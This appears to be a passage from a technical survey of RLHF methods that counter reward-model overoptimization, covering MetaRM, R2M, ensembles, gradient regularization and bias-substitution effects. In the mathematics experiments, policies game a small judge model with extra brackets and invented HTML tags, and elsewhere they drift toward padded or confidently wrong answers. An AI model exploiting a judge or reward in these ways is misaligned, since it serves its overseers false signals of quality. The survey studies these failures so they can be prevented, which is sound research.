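For a reward model that is linear in its parameters, this method learns less from comparisons that also help to separate the new responses, which is the opposite of what Dou and colleagues say it does. Suppose the preferred response in an old comparison has a reward 1 higher than the other response. The loss pushes that lead up with strength $\sigma(-1)$, or 0.27. If the temporary move widens the lead to 2, the strength drops to 0.12, and if it narrows the lead to 0, the strength rises to 0.50. The move widens the lead in comparisons that agree with separating the new responses, so those comparisons get smaller updates. Large neural networks may behave differently, but the published derivation doesn't establish the claimed effect.

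Separation is also a doubtful target, because $J$ depends only on the size of each difference. If the reward model wrongly scores padded answers higher, widening that gap would increase $J$. Only the old comparisons show which response should score higher.

MetaRM's evaluation has an advantage over most of the work covered here because people judged the results. Dou and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models over several rounds without new preference labels, and compared each round's model with the fine-tuned starting model on 100 prompts.

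| Task | Human-judged wins and losses, round 1 | Best round | Following round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 48–20 | 72–6 (round 3) | 68–5 |
| Helpfulness | 44–17 | 69–2 (round 3) | 65–12 |
| Summaries | 54–30 | 77–16 (round 4) | 69–19 |

The decline after the best round could be overoptimization returning, but differences of this size on 100 prompts could also be chance. The preprint *MetaRM* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compares the best round with other methods. People preferred it to standard PPO by 67 to 5 on helpfulness and by 54 to 27 on summaries. Choosing the best of several rounds favours MetaRM. The method also differs from standard PPO in more than the temporary step, so a better control would repeat the same rounds of reward and policy training with $\eta=0$.

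*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces R2M, which gives the reward model the policy's last-layer hidden states, the numerical representations from which the policy predicts each token. An attention module extracts information from these states and combines it with the reward model's own representation of the response. The policy's states get more influence as training goes on. Huang and colleagues motivate the use of hidden states by showing that they are more alike for responses with the same human preference label than for responses with different labels.

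R2M updates the reward model after every policy step. From each group of responses to a prompt, it takes the one with the highest learned reward as preferred and the lowest as rejected. It trains only the attention module and the final scoring layer on these pairs, which keeps computation low. R2M needs no new human labels but, like other self-labelling methods, it can reinforce the reward model's mistakes.

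A second loss is meant to keep scores within a group from bunching together. It turns the scores into probabilities and lowers their entropy. But Huang and colleagues first standardize the scores to a fixed mean and spread, so doubling all the gaps between scores leaves this loss unchanged. The loss favours scores that set one response apart from the rest, whether or not its quality justifies the gap.

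R2M's reported gains over a standard policy-gradient method are 5.2 to 8.0 points in win rate on AlpacaEval 2, or 2.9 to 6.1 points after controlling for length. On summaries the gain is 6.3 points. The smaller length-controlled gain suggests that part of the improvement on AlpacaEval 2 comes from longer answers. Two baselines are useful tests of the design. One never trains the new module, and the other updates only the scoring layer of an ordinary reward model. None of the baselines is bilevel, although R2M creates a new coupling between the policy and the reward model. Updating the policy now changes its hidden states and therefore the score of a fixed text, but the policy update treats that score as given.

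### Penalizing uncertain rewards

A developer can also leave the reward model's errors in place and make the policy more cautious. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) applies this idea in the gold-model setting that Gao and colleagues introduced. The developer trains several reward models $r_1,\dots,r_K$ on the same human labels and gives the policy a conservative combination of their scores, such as

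$$r_{\text{worst}}=\min_k r_k\qquad\text{or}\qquad r_{\text{unc}}=\bar r-c\,\mathrm{Var}(r_1,\dots,r_K),$$

where $\bar r$ is the mean score and $c$ sets the strength of the penalty. Both lower the reward where the models disagree. The target is overoptimization, including the kind that comes from noisy labels rather than from mismatch. No new labels are necessary, but every response needs a score from every model.

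The five length-based reward models from the previous section add between 0.6 and 1.4 units of reward per extra 50 words. With $\beta=1$, a policy trained on their average produces the padded answer 42 percent of the time. If the developer instead shifts each model so that the reference policy's average score is zero, then trains on the worst-case score, the padded answer's share falls to 13 percent and mean true utility rises from 0.04 to 0.59. All five models still rank the padded answer first, so training on the worst-case score only slows the policy's move towards it.

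The shift matters because comparisons don't fix any reward model's zero point. If the developer instead set the padded answer's score to zero in all five models, their scores would differ for the shorter answers but not for the padded one. The worst-case score would then penalize the shorter answers, and the padded answer's share would rise to 80 percent.

Wolf and colleagues combined the reward models from successive rounds of iterative RLHF into ensembles. With reward models of 70 million parameters, averaging their scores gave no significant improvement over using the latest model alone. With 160 million parameters, both averaging the scores and taking the worst-case score gave substantial improvements, and by the fourth round both performed nearly as well as pooling all the comparisons. Averaging the models' parameters instead of their scores needs only one model at training time and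 performed about as well as the score ensemble.

### Staying away from sharp peaks

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, begin with an objective close to that of PBRL, the penalty method for bilevel problems. The policy should earn a high learned reward and also produce responses whose comparisons the reward model predicts well. Measuring the second part would require labels for the policy's current outputs, so they replace it with a penalty on the size of the policy gradient:

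$$\max_\theta\; J(\theta)-\gamma\,\|\nabla_\theta J(\theta)\|^2,$$

where $J$ is now the expected learned reward.

The reasoning is that exploited errors tend to be sharp peaks in the learned reward. If similar responses have similar true quality, then a learned reward that differs sharply between them must be wrong about at least one. Ackermann and colleagues prove a lower bound on the resulting prediction error. For example, suppose similar responses never differ by more than 0.1 in true reward, but 10 percent of the policy's pairs are similar responses whose learned rewards differ by more than 3. The reward model's average loss is then at least 0.037 higher than that of the true reward. The proof that flat regions contain few such pairs assumes a policy with normally distributed continuous actions, which a language model doesn't have.

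The gradient is zero at the top of any smooth peak, sharp or flat, so the penalty is zero there too. The penalty instead makes sharp peaks harder for gradient ascent to settle on. Near a peak with curvature $c$, it raises the effective curvature to $c+2\gamma c^2$. With a step size of 0.1, plain gradient ascent overshoots and moves away from any peak with a curvature above 20. With $\gamma=0.1$, that threshold falls to 7.8.

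In practice, the algorithm computes the policy gradient, moves the parameters slightly along it, computes the gradient again and uses the difference between the two gradients. The method requires no new labels, and reusing the same responses for both gradients keeps the added computation small. In one mathematics experiment, the policy update took 150 milliseconds instead of 60, but generating the responses took 7.4 seconds, so the total time rose by about 1 percent.

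The strongest evidence comes from grade-school mathematics problems, where a small language model judged the answers and the researchers could check true accuracy. Without regularization, the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter policy fell from 37.5 percent to 1.9 percent. Policies in these experiments learned to confuse the judge with extra brackets and invented HTML tags. Accuracy was 55.5 percent with a KL penalty and 67.8 percent with gradient regularization. For a smaller policy, the judge's score kept rising while true accuracy fell and the gradient grew. The rising score and falling accuracy are direct evidence of overoptimization.

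With reward models trained on preferences, the advantage was smaller. GPT-4.1 nano supplied the preferences and judged win rates against reference responses:

| Regularization | 0.5B model | 1.5B model | 3B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularization | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

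Reference resets periodically replace the reference policy with the current policy, as OCRM does. Ackermann and colleagues argue that resets also lead to flatter regions, because training continues long enough after each reset for the gradient to shrink. On summaries, resets raised a 1-billion-parameter model's win rate from 62.2 to 78.1 percent, and no fixed penalty weight did as well.

This seems to contradict Wolf and colleagues, who found that continuing from the previous policy was risky. Their settings probably explain the difference. They used a KL penalty weight of only 0.0001 and reward models of at most 160 million parameters, so their policies had often already overoptimized by the end of the first round. If the reference is reset to such a policy, the KL penalty discourages the next policy from moving away from its mistakes.

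Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that gradient regularization could also steer a policy towards a region that is flat but wrong. They saw no such case, but a reward that rises steadily with length could plausibly cause one. Such a reward has no sharp peak, and small changes to an answer change its score only slightly, but strong optimization still leads to padding.

### When one correction strengthens another error

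Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Bias Substitution* that the obvious fix for a known bias such as length, subtracting it from the reward, can make a policy worse.

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the reward model overrates both length and confidence:

| Answer | True utility | Learned reward | Reference policy | Trained policy | With length corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
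| Short and correct | 1 | 1 | 90% | 40% | 69% |
| Long and correct | 0.8 | 4 | 5% | 44% | 3% |
| Short, confident and wrong | −1 | 3 | 5% | 16% | 28% |

The penalty weight $\beta$ is 1. The length correction lowers the long answer's reward from 4 to its true value of 0.8. The reward model now scores two answers correctly instead of one, and it ranks many more of the reference policy's pairs correctly. But the policy moves some of the long answer's probability to the wrong answer, and mean true utility falls from 0.59 to 0.43.

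Lamparth and colleagues showed a similar effect in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. They subtracted either 4 or 8 units of reward per 100 tokens and trained with four random seeds per setting. Responses became shorter, as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended trivia questions correctly. Its score on a multiple-choice test didn't change. Without the length penalty, the same training didn't change confidence or accuracy, so the penalty caused both changes.

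They interpret this as optimization pressure moving from length to confidence. A more direct explanation is also possible. Hedging and reasoning take up words, so a strong length penalty discourages both even if the reward model does not score confident responses higher. Either way, a developer who checked only the length of responses would have counted the correction as a success.

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score computed on a fixed test distribution can distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias elsewhere or overcorrects. This holds even if the test includes the true reward of every response, because the harm appears only on outputs that the newly trained policy favours. To detect these failures, one can train or simulate a policy against the corrected reward, then measure true quality and several possible biases on its outputs. The researchers surveyed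 30 published corrections and found that none had enough reported evidence of this kind. Although a length correction can be made without new human labels, checking it properly requires them unless a trustworthy automatic test exists.

### Costs and missing comparisons

| Correction | Main target | New human labels | Main added cost | Bilevel comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative RLHF | Mismatch | Every round | Labelling and retraining | Yes, in small experiments |
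| OCRM | Mismatch | None | Periodic reward-model refits | None |
| MetaRM | Mismatch | None | Sampling and one extra gradient per step | None |
| R2M | Mismatch | None | A small module and frequent updates to it | None |
| Conservative ensembles | Overoptimization | None | Several reward models | None, but Bukharin and colleagues tested them against adversarial search |
| Gradient regularization | Overoptimization | None | A second policy gradient | None |
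| Correcting a single bias | Overoptimization of a known feature | Only to check the result | Training and testing a new policy | None |

The comparisons with iterative RLHF also may not test its strongest form. Pooling old preference comparisons adds little expense once the developer has paid for them, and moving the KL reference raised PPO's win rate by about eight points in the OCRM ablation without changing the reward model. A bilevel method that uses either technique needs a baseline that uses it too. Otherwise, a gain from ordinary training choices could be mistaken for a gain from the hypergradient.
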